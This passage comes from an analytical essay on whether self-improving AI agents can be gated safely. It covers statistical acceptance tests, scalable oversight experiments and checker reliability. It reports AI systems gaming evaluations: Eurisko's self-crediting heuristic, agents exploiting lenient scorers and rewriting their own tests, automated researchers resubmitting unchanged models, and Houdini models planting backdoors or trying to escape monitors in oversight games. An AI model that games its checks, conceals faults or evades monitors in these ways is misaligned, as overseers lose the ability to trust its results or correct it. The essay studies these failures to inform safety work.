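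With this added protection, the gate also rejects more good changes. A good successor that fails only 0.1% of its jobs passes 348 tests without a failure about 71% of the time, but passes 1,265 only about 28% of the time. The developers could allow a few failures, but they would then need more tests for the same protection. They also need fresh tests of the whole successor each time, since a new tool may cause a fault in an old part.

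### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine requires a proof that a change is worth making. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace that proof with statistical evidence and use a risk budget to limit mistakes over the whole series. Their gate works as follows:

1. The agent proposes changes and may try them out on development data.
2. It selects one candidate. The gate then fixes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
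3. The gate reserves part of the risk budget before it sees any results.
4. It compares both versions on fresh examples, and installs the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough for the reserved share.
5. It records the share as spent even if the candidate fails or the test is interrupted.

The last step prevents an agent from trying 100 useless changes and counting only the one that passed by luck. For the same reason, restarting the program must not reset the count.

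Wu and colleagues proved that with a 5% error budget, the chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the score is at most 5%. If the scoring rule stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change raises the true score. The theorem does not guarantee that the gate will accept any changes, and it does not limit the risk of rare disasters that barely affect the average score. It also requires that the agent be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

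In one experiment, the system adjusted the precision of a program that estimates areas under curves. It made 40 proposals in each of 2,000 runs. In 76.5% of the runs, a gate that used only eight examples per proposal accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine did so in none, and its final success rate was slightly higher, at 77.7% against 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons as the eight-example gate. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% risk of error on each change also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

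In simulations that mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes, this simpler gate accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 3% to 4% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine did so in only 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, but nearly all the mistakes it avoided were useless changes rather than harmful ones. When even the largest available improvements were modest, it accepted about 0.3 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the simpler gate.

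They also tried the method on an image classifier. The gate compared the first candidate with the original on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The candidate alone was right on 3,941, and the original alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. A separate test measured a gain of 12 percentage points. For the next candidate, the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure runs as designed, but they are little evidence of how it would perform over a long series of changes.

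Wu and colleagues proved that the gate will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually if the shares have a finite total and each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence. A cap of 512 yes-or-no results per change limits the evidence in this way, though the theorem does not usefully predict when the gate would stop. To keep improving, the agent needs stronger evidence for later changes.

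### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a less strict goal. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. This lets it allow more risk after a run of good changes, because one bad change after nine good ones makes up only a tenth of the total.

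TRUST calculates the error risk it allows on a change by multiplying the part of the budget it uses on that change by one more than the number of changes it has already accepted. If it uses one percentage point of its budget, it can allow a 1% risk before it has accepted any changes and a 10% risk after nine. A language model helps decide how much of the budget to use on each proposal. The guarantee holds even if the model's judgments are poor, because the total budget is fixed.

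Gao and colleagues compared five gates on question-answering and coding tasks, with two language models and 30 proposals in each run. These are averages over the six combinations of task and model:

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Largest fall along the way (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE, which tests each change separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
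| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The two Statistical Gödel Machine gates accepted only three changes in total across all the runs, partly because each task had only 200 validation examples. Even if it used all 200, Wu and colleagues' simplest test, with a 5% budget divided as above, would require a measured gain of about 19 percentage points on the first attempt and 28 on the tenth, which few changes to an agent achieve.

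TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. In the main experiments, the gate treated a change as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points, and it allowed an expected 30% of accepted changes to be that bad. Five accepted changes that each lower the true score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, and none of them would count as an error. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining from the data how large that correction should be.

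Limiting the share of bad changes makes sense when the damage is reversible. If one new tool in 40 makes the payroll agent slower, the developers can remove it. But 39 good tools do not compensate for a change that sends the payroll to a fraudster, so the developers need to limit the chance that even one such change gets through.

### Limited risk and unlimited improvement

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* asks whether a gate can limit its total risk and still accept useful changes forever. The paper sets two conditions:

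- The sum of all the δₙ, the chances of accepting each proposal if it is harmful, must be finite, so the total risk stays limited.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ, the chances of accepting each proposal if it is useful, must be infinite, so that the expected number of useful changes has no upper limit.

The conflict arises because useful and harmful changes can look alike. Suppose the gate sees one score for each proposal. The scores of useful and harmful changes follow bell curves of the same width, and the averages are one standard deviation apart. To accept fewer harmful changes, the gate must raise its pass mark, which also excludes more useful ones. For this amount of overlap, the paper's general inequality becomes

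TPRₙ ≤ 2.72 × δₙ^(2/3).

With the 5% budget above, the gate's chance of accepting a useful change is at most about 1 in 1,750 by the hundredth proposal. Since δₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*², the upper limit on TPRₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(4/3), and those limits have a finite sum. Even if every proposal in an endless series were useful, the gate would accept fewer than one in total, on average.

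The paper proves that the two conditions conflict whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1 and the overlap meets certain mathematical requirements. Some slower schedules, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), also have a finite total, and a gate that uses one could meet both conditions. But progress would still be slow. With the same bell curves and a total risk of 1, the best possible gate accepts at most about 9 useful changes in 100 proposals, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. A total of 1 is also generous, since it allows one false acceptance on average if every proposal is harmful. With a total of 5%, the best possible gate accepts at most about eight useful changes in a million proposals.

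To solve this, the paper replaces the score with a proof. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle, and changing its controller's weights by one unit moves the path by at most 50 centimetres. Then any change smaller than 0.2 units is safe. A gate that accepts only these changes can accept any number of them without making a false acceptance.

The number of changes is unlimited, but they must all stay within 0.2 units of the original controller, which limits how much they can improve it. To go further, the developers must verify a new starting point. The safe region can be very small for neural networks. By the paper's calculation, it fits about 3.5 ordinary training steps for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about 2.3 for a model with 7 billion weights.

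In a test on GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes inside a larger region were safe. But the researcher had estimated that region's size from samples, and 50 trials without a failure are, alone, consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. A change counted as safe if the model did not become much worse at predicting text, so the test did not measure whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

Statistical gates and proofs differ less sharply than the paper suggests. The robot's gate is also a simple rule for accepting or rejecting changes. It avoids the conflict because no harmful change lies within the safe region, whereas the theorem assumes that harmful changes can occur wherever useful ones do. Developers can sometimes create such a region by limiting what a change can affect. The paper itself says that its result may not apply if they restrict changes in this way, or if changes come from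 a discrete set, as edits to code do. It also says that an ordinary statistical gate may be good enough for a series of 100 changes or fewer.

The theorem also assumes that the overlap between useful and harmful changes does not shrink towards zero over the series. More tests can shrink it. Suppose useful successors fail 0.1% of their jobs and harmful ones fail at least 1%. If the gate runs the growing number of clean tests needed to stay within the 5% budget, it accepts 28% of useful changes at the hundredth proposal and 4.5% at the millionth. These chances fall slowly enough that their sum is infinite. If all of the first million proposals were useful, the gate would accept about 56,000 of them, and its total risk would still be at most 5%.

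The two conditions are therefore compatible if the supply of good evidence keeps growing. But a million proposals could require nearly 3 billion tests, and even a short series may need more evidence than the company has. A company with 500 employees, for example, produces 500 payslips a month. If the agent tested its changes only on new payslips and used each one once, the first 100 changes would take nearly 18 years.

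## Whether the ability to check grows with capability

If the payroll company runs short of payslips to test on, a more capable agent might make up for the shortage by writing better tests, searching for counterexamples and supplying proofs. But it would also propose changes that are harder to check. Premise 5 is that the agent's ability to check changes keeps up with their difficulty.

### When checking is easier than producing

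Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but one multiplication confirms them. Checking is this easy when the answer comes with a certificate, which is evidence that a simple procedure can verify however hard it was to find. A formal proof is one kind of certificate. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions another from optimisation, the dual certificate, which confirms that no better solution exists.

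Suppose the payroll agent has four hours of server time tonight and every job takes an hour. An A job saves £3, a B job saves £2, and only three A jobs are waiting. The planner proposes three A jobs and one B job, which would save £11. Checking that no other plan saves more doesn't require going through them all. Four jobs at £2 each would save £8, and each A job adds £1 to that, so with at most three A jobs, no plan can save more than £11. With thousands of jobs, the best plan would be much harder to find, but checking a certificate like this one would still take only simple arithmetic.

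Some of the most important properties rarely come with a certificate of safety. If every change had one, premise 5 would cause little trouble, because the checker could stay simple while the proposals became more ingenious, as long as it had time to read the certificates.

The absence of hidden faults is an example. Tests cannot establish it, as Dijkstra remarked, and hiding a fault can be much easier than finding it. A few lines of code could misdirect a payment whenever an invoice carries one particular 12-character reference. A tester who could not read the code would have to guess that reference from nearly 5 billion billion combinations of letters and digits. A proof could rule out the fault, but only if the specification covers it.

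Long-term effects take too long to appear in a test. A better forecaster would help with a 30-year pension scheme only if people had reason to trust its 30-year forecasts, and a track record for such forecasts builds up very slowly.

It is also hard to check whether an agent has kept its goal. Two planners with different goals can produce the same plans in every test if the tests include only situations where the goals agree.

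In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar distinction for research on AI safety. They call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether the answer is right, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on today's AI implies about a more capable one.

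Scientists often recover from such misjudgements by trying things out. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But developers who wrongly approve a dangerous successor may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also expect these judgements to become harder as agents improve, because the agents' work will be more complex and there will be more kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

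### A model of the two growth rates

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a series of changes can continue. At the start, the agent can check changes with a difficulty of up to 100, and the hardest change it proposes has a difficulty of 20. Each accepted change makes the agent 30% more capable and its next proposal 30% harder to check. Whether the series can continue depends on how much each change also improves the agent's ability to check.

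| Growth in checking with each change | Changes it can check before it must stop | Capability by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 | 14 times |
| 20% | 21 | 247 times |
| 30% or more | No limit | No limit |

With 20% growth, the 21st change has a difficulty of 3,801, just within the agent's limit of 3,834. The 22nd has a difficulty of 4,941, which exceeds the new limit of 4,601.

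Faster growth in the agent's ability to check changes helps more than a higher starting level. If the agent could check changes of difficulty 200 at the start, 10% growth would let it check 14 changes rather than ten. Doubling the growth rate to 20% instead would let it check 21.

An agent that reaches the limit of what it can check can still make easier changes, if any useful ones remain, but it has to know that it has reached the limit. An agent that requires proofs finds out when it cannot produce one that its checker accepts. But a reviewer who doesn't understand a change well enough to check it may see nothing wrong and approve it.

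### Christiano's ten improvements

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano pointed out that ten improvements of 30% multiply efficiency by about 13.8 (1.3¹⁰). He considered 30% relatively small for a significant software change, so he expected tens of changes rather than billions.

The same calculation is a reason to be cautious about premise 5. Suppose the checker that approved the first change can judge agents up to ten times as capable as the original. After nine modest improvements, the agent is 10.6 times as capable, which is beyond what the checker can judge.

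Christiano proposed having each version oversee the next, rather than leaving the first checker in charge. He also argued that an AI with human-level reasoning would be as good as people at assessing whether a system is reliable. If the agent's ability to check improves as fast as its other abilities, the agent is in the bottom row of the table. Experiments with language models only partly support that assumption.

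### How well models judge stronger models

Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers too. But stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. When a strong model produced the answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

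*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the others. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. Newer models are better at both solving and checking, so the exact scores matter less than the general pattern that an improvement in the producer can cancel out an improvement in the checker.

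A more capable agent might help by explaining its work, as the tool-AI proposal of 2016 assumed. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's justification helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts everything scores only 50%.

Training that made models much more accurate left this score roughly unchanged or lowered it, mainly because of losses on wrong answers. In one case, the readers were other language models, judging wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. These answers had fooled them when shown without justifications. After reading the justifications, they recognised 72% of the answers as wrong. This fell to 60% once the model that wrote the answers had been trained further on people's preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest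 that this further training made wrong answers sound more convincing.

Nineteen students also judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without seeing a justification and 80.9% with one, though the difference is small and comes from a small study. Justifications were more useful when they included outside information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the results of a fact-check.

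Help from a model can still improve checking. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions much better than either the model or the people did alone. The payroll agent's improvements could likewise help its reviewers, but its developers would have to measure whether they did.

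### Overseeing a stronger system in several steps

Most of these experiments involved honest mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the harder case in which the stronger system tries to defeat its overseer. They called the overseer the Guard and its opponent Houdini, and had language models of different abilities play both roles in four games:

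- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI in a simulated company tries to escape, and a monitor tries to stop it.

They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win 10 out of 11 games. They then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

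In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis, which is encouraging for premise 5. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdinis more. More capable Houdinis won more often there, but mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. The faults that worked were no harder for the Guard to detect.

Engels and colleagues used these results to calculate the chances of a procedure close to starting small. A trusted Guard oversees a slightly abler system. If it succeeds, that system becomes the Guard for the next one, and so on. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply. When the final system was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the best number of steps gave these results:

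| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chances of success were generally lower for still stronger final systems.

Whether smaller steps improve the odds depends on how well a Guard does against a Houdini of the same general ability. The following figures come from applying the study's formula to invented cases in which each extra point of general ability adds one point to both players' skill at the game.

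| Guard's lead over an equally able Houdini | Gap in general ability to cover | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 1,000 points | 24% | 72% | 85% |

Starting small requires a checker that can reliably catch an opponent of its own ability. If the checker, or Guard, has no lead over such an opponent, its odds are only about even on each step, however small, and it is less likely to win many of these games in a row than to win one difficult game. With a large lead, each small step is nearly safe, so a series of them can cover a gap too large for the Guard to handle in one step.

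The study measured only single steps, and the figures for chains are calculations that treat the steps as independent. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, in simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier. The percentages are more useful for comparing the four games than for predicting what would happen in real systems. An agent with no wish to deceive would be easier to oversee, but its developers cannot assume in advance that it has no such wish.

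### AI systems that repair other AI systems

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a more hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Each one read earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and used the score to choose its next attempt.

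The evaluation made cheating difficult. The automated researchers never saw the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. Another test for each kind of misbehaviour was completely hidden from them. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven kinds for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the automated researchers' best method beat the best human one. The comparison was uneven, because each person submitted an idea without a chance to revise it, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

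Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to premise 5, in which a weaker model helped correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its work, and the audit covered only the ten chosen kinds of misbehaviour.

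In both experiments, people had already decided what to measure, so the results support premise 5 for known failures with good tests. When a failure is new or too rare to have a test, an automated researcher has no test score to improve.

Slow tests are another problem. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for several days, nobody can try hundreds of remedies at 30 minutes each. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None became a reported method, but an automated researcher that tried harder to avoid detection might cheat without being caught.

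Someone also has to combine all the test results into a decision about the successor. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a successor is safe. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, together they may do little more than double the odds. Treating them as independent could then make the overall verdict wrong even if every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect this mistake to be especially likely with automated research, because copies of one model share their training and may produce more studies than people can compare.

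### When output grows faster than review

Human code review shows what can happen when checking falls behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the main program.

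By April 2026, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61. The company responded by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
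| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have replaced people successfully, or there may have been damage that these measures miss. He and colleagues note that the measures reveal little about security incidents or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

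In the model above, the agent stops when a change becomes too hard to check. This company had an output target and kept going with less human review. Its AI reviewers increased the amount of checking, but the study did not measure how many serious faults they caught.

Programmers disagree about whether that is a good trade. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some who see human review as the obstacle to faster work and others who want people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view and even instructs AI agents that humans must not review code.

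### Whether to build the checking tools first

An agent should therefore build checking tools before it adds other capabilities. The payroll agent's list begins with a calculator, a code tester and a proof checker, which are among the easiest changes to verify. Special-purpose programs that people have already verified could further extend the range of changes the agent can check.

Suppose that, in the model, each ordinary change improves the agent's checking by 10% and makes its next proposal 30% harder to check. Suppose the agent can also build checking tools, each of which improves its checking by 40% without making its proposals harder to check. If every third change is a checking tool, then over three changes checking improves by 69.4% and difficulty rises by 69%, so the agent's checking keeps up and it can continue modifying itself.

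After 30 changes, however, it has made only 20 ordinary improvements. A rival that skipped the tools has made 30, so the rival is nearly 14 times as capable. The rival could check only its first ten changes.

This is why some people expect competition to defeat the careful order. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, the imaginary friend objects that a less scrupulous team will eventually build an AI too, however cautiously the first team uses its own. Christiano's essay on Arbital also considers the worry that careful developers will fall behind while competitors let their systems' values change. He would leave the problem to a human-level AI, which is reasonable if the AI is as good at judging reliability as at producing changes. But the experiments on stronger models' errors give reason to doubt that the two abilities will stay equal.

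The careful order could fail even without competition, because nobody may know how to build the most important checking tools. A common idea is to divide a hard judgement into easier questions, as when two AI systems debate and a person decides a single disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of these questions will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods cannot combine answers well when their errors are related. Training an AI on people's approval does not solve this either, since it rewards mistakes that people miss.

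Developers can keep to the careful order within their own project by limiting other improvements to changes no harder than the gate can handle. Tests with planted faults could show where that limit is. The rule would not bind rivals, and the tests would not cover faults that nobody knows how to plant.

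## When a change alters the checker

If the agent can make only the changes its gate can check, the most useful change will eventually be a better gate. This is the fifth change on the payroll agent's list, and a mistake in it affects every later check. Premise 6 is that the checker stays sound while the agent changes.

### A fixed checker or an improving one

If the developers keep the original checker, whatever they established about it at the start still holds, but it doesn't benefit from the agent's new abilities. If they let the agent improve the checker, it may be able to check harder changes, but a fault in one version can lead it to approve a worse fault in the next.

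*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measured how a fixed checker limits an agent that repairs small programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, giving the agent counterexamples (inputs on which its program failed) reduced its calls to the checker but did not expand the set of tasks it could solve. The agent reached a new target only when Lu changed its permissions, and Lu proved that no program allowed under the old rules could have reached that target.

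Keeping the checker fixed is less of a problem when changes come with certificates. Milawa's Level 1 checker never changed, but the prover could still use its growing abilities to build proofs that rested on Level 1. A new planner has no such certificate, so a fixed checker would have to judge the planner by the tests the checker already has.

Those tests can become less useful even if nobody changes them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a robot learning to grasp. At first it mostly misses, so checking whether the object has left the table is informative. A more capable version lifts the object every time but may squeeze hard enough to damage it, and the robot would still pass the same check. Similarly, a test that catches wrong payroll totals won't catch a planner that gets the totals right but pays the wrong people.

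A checker that improves could add a test for damage or for wrong recipients, but its errors spread. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, lists four uses of a checker's verdicts: choosing training examples, ranking versions, supplying rewards during training, and deciding whether the robot may act. The same error affects all four uses and looks like a correct result in each. A successor that learned from those examples and ranked highest will tend to share the error.

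We cannot tell from the new checker's own verdicts whether it is better. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that accepting more updates does not make a revised checker better. Suppose the payroll agent's old checker accepts 30 of 100 proposed changes and its new one accepts 60. The new checker may have stopped rejecting 30 good changes or started accepting 30 bad ones.

### Eurisko and unearned credit

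An early example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding useful ideas, could create and modify other heuristics. Each heuristic had a worth score that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery, and Eurisko relied more on heuristics with high scores.

Lenat reported that one new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. When he examined it, he found that it looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of contributors. This could happen without any intention to cheat, because the program created many variations and favoured the ones with high scores.

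Any heuristic could edit the records of credit. Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent, because the heuristics could also edit any safeguard he added to the code. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not modify.

Modern self-editing agents have also raised their scores without doing the task better, as Zhang and colleagues reported of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

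### Agents that write their own tests

An agent can also mislead itself by writing poor tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both its program and the tests used to judge it. A separate evaluation, hidden from the models, measured how well the programs played when the games behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the last move.

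All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and later overwrote it, and their tests changed to reflect the new program's mistaken assumptions.

Two simple rules did not solve the problem. One allowed the models to change their tests only by making them stricter, and the other required each program to beat a trivial opponent. On the game Breakout, four of six models had lower average scores under each rule than with no rule. The researchers ran each combination only three times and the results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that the rules do harm, but it does suggest that they are not enough.

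Guo and colleagues also proved a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. If α is the chance of rejecting an acceptable change and β is the chance of accepting a harmful one, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probability of any observation after an acceptable change and its probability after a harmful one. Suppose the only evidence is whether a change passes the agent's tests, and 99% of acceptable changes and 95% of harmful ones pass. TV is then 0.04, so the two error rates must add up to at least 96%. A gate that accepts every passing change rejects 1% of the acceptable changes and lets through 95% of the harmful ones. Studying the same results more carefully cannot bring that total below 96%. To do better, the agent needs evidence that differs more between acceptable and harmful changes. Its own tests can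 sometimes provide this, but in these experiments they often did not.

### The robot that misjudged its successes

In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robots, mostly in simulation, and saved useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a case from this study in which one saved success checker was wrong on 91% of the later attempts it passed.

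In most of the experiments, an outside judge scored the programs during development. The 91% figure comes from a condition called self-exploration, in which the agents practised without instructions or a judge, so each agent had to work out for itself whether an attempt had succeeded.

In its first session, one agent built a checker to judge whether an object had ended up in the right place. It calibrated the checker on 16 attempts. Only three were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the calibration never tested the checker on an object that moved to the wrong place. Even for failures where nothing moves, three correct verdicts out of three would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

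The checker went on to pass 699 attempts, about 636 of them wrongly. The robot also used the checker's verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. This run's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without that checker. Runs with identical setups often differed widely in this study, so the checker may not explain the whole gap.

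Saved rules could also be too strict. In the same study, an agent practising on a real robot set itself a maximum reach of 0.49 metres. Tilting the gripper by 15° would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres, and the robot failed in both test scenes beyond the agent's limit. Such a false rejection can last a long time because the agent never makes the attempts that would show that the rule is wrong.

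### Grading that the agent cannot change

One response is to keep the checker out of the agent's reach, as Lenat did. Guo and colleagues tested this with a sealed audit. Before a new version takes effect, a program outside the agent's control runs the old and new versions on hidden cases. The program keeps the old version if the new one is clearly worse, and returns only its decision to the agent.

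On Breakout, all six models ended with higher average scores with the audit than with no gate. One rose from 7.9 to 30.0 points. Five of the six had lower final averages when they were told their audit scores, possibly because they began to optimize for the audit.

In a smaller comparison, four models each made the same number of proposals with and without a gate. They averaged 7.7 points with no gate, 13.9 with a gate based on their own tests, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from rejecting some changes, even without outside evidence. The audit could also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. It rejected all 19 later proposals, which prevented further losses but left the agent below its earlier best.

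*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a similar separation. The agent can propose edits to its prompts, tools, skills and memory, but it cannot write to the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the gate and the budget. The kernel keeps its own record of what the agent ran and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the kernel's files. An unusually large gain is held until a person reviews it, since it may come from a scoring error.

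Preventing an agent from editing a scoring program does not correct the mistakes already in it. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within a single iteration. In one task, an agent had to design the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. It got the official size down to one parameter by storing the others where the scoring program did not count them. Two of the verifiers Ganesan had written stayed exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. He saw no attempts to read the hidden data or escape the sandbox, though he did not search the logs systematically for them.

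In two of the four cases, the agents described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading those reports was an easy extra check. He repaired the scoring rules himself, and one astronomy task needed four rewrites. The kernel was fixed only in the sense that the agent could not change it.

The experiment provides little evidence about a long series of self-modifications. The gate tested only one change the system had written for itself, a set of working tips, and rejected it because it doubled the cost. The initial version of the agent produced all the discoveries Ganesan reports.

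### Why checkers fail together

Several checkers can catch one another's mistakes only if they make different ones, as with Christiano's supervisors. Language models trained on similar text may have learned the same misconceptions. Two test suites drawn from the same old payslips will both lack payments in yen. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that a checker retrained on examples it chose itself can reproduce its own blind spots.

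Checkers' mistakes can also partly overlap. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful changes, and both miss the same 8% because neither learned to recognise that kind of change. If their other mistakes are unrelated, both will miss just over 8% of harmful changes, compared with 1% if all their mistakes were unrelated. Adding ten more checkers with the same training would still leave about 8% undetected.

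Developers can look for a shared blind spot by planting 1,000 faults of known kinds and counting how many both checkers miss. Both would miss about ten if their mistakes were unrelated, and about 80 if they shared the blind spot.

Ganesan's system shows how several different checks can miss the same thing. In its autonomous mode, an agent writes the verifier for a new task, and three automatic checks replace human approval:

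1. The kernel tries the verifier on cases with known answers.
2. A second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. After the search, a third agent that has never seen the verifier writes its own checker and tests the result.

In the first run, the second agent found that the "best known result" for the task was out of date. Without this check, the system would have claimed a discovery for matching a result that was already public.

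In another run, all three checks missed a reversed score. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known method used 180. The agent had set the scale backwards, so a method with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the 180-comparison record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have left it out of the final report. The checks tested whether the verifier distinguished valid methods from invalid ones, but not whether better methods scored higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake on a chip-design task, so a human reviewer might have missed it too.

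### Diverse double-compiling

A tampered compiler can pass hidden code on to its successors. GCC's comparison of its own versions cannot detect this fault when the versions share it, but compilers have a precise remedy for it.

In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a method called diverse double-compiling. Suppose developers have the source code of compiler A and a compiled copy they do not trust, which was supposedly produced by A compiling its own source code. They also have compiler T, which comes from somewhere else.

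1. They use T to compile A's source code. The result, A1, has different machine code from the suspect copy because T translates programs differently, but it should behave as A's source code specifies.
2. They use A1 to compile A's source code again, which produces A2.
3. They compare A2 with the suspect copy, bit by bit.

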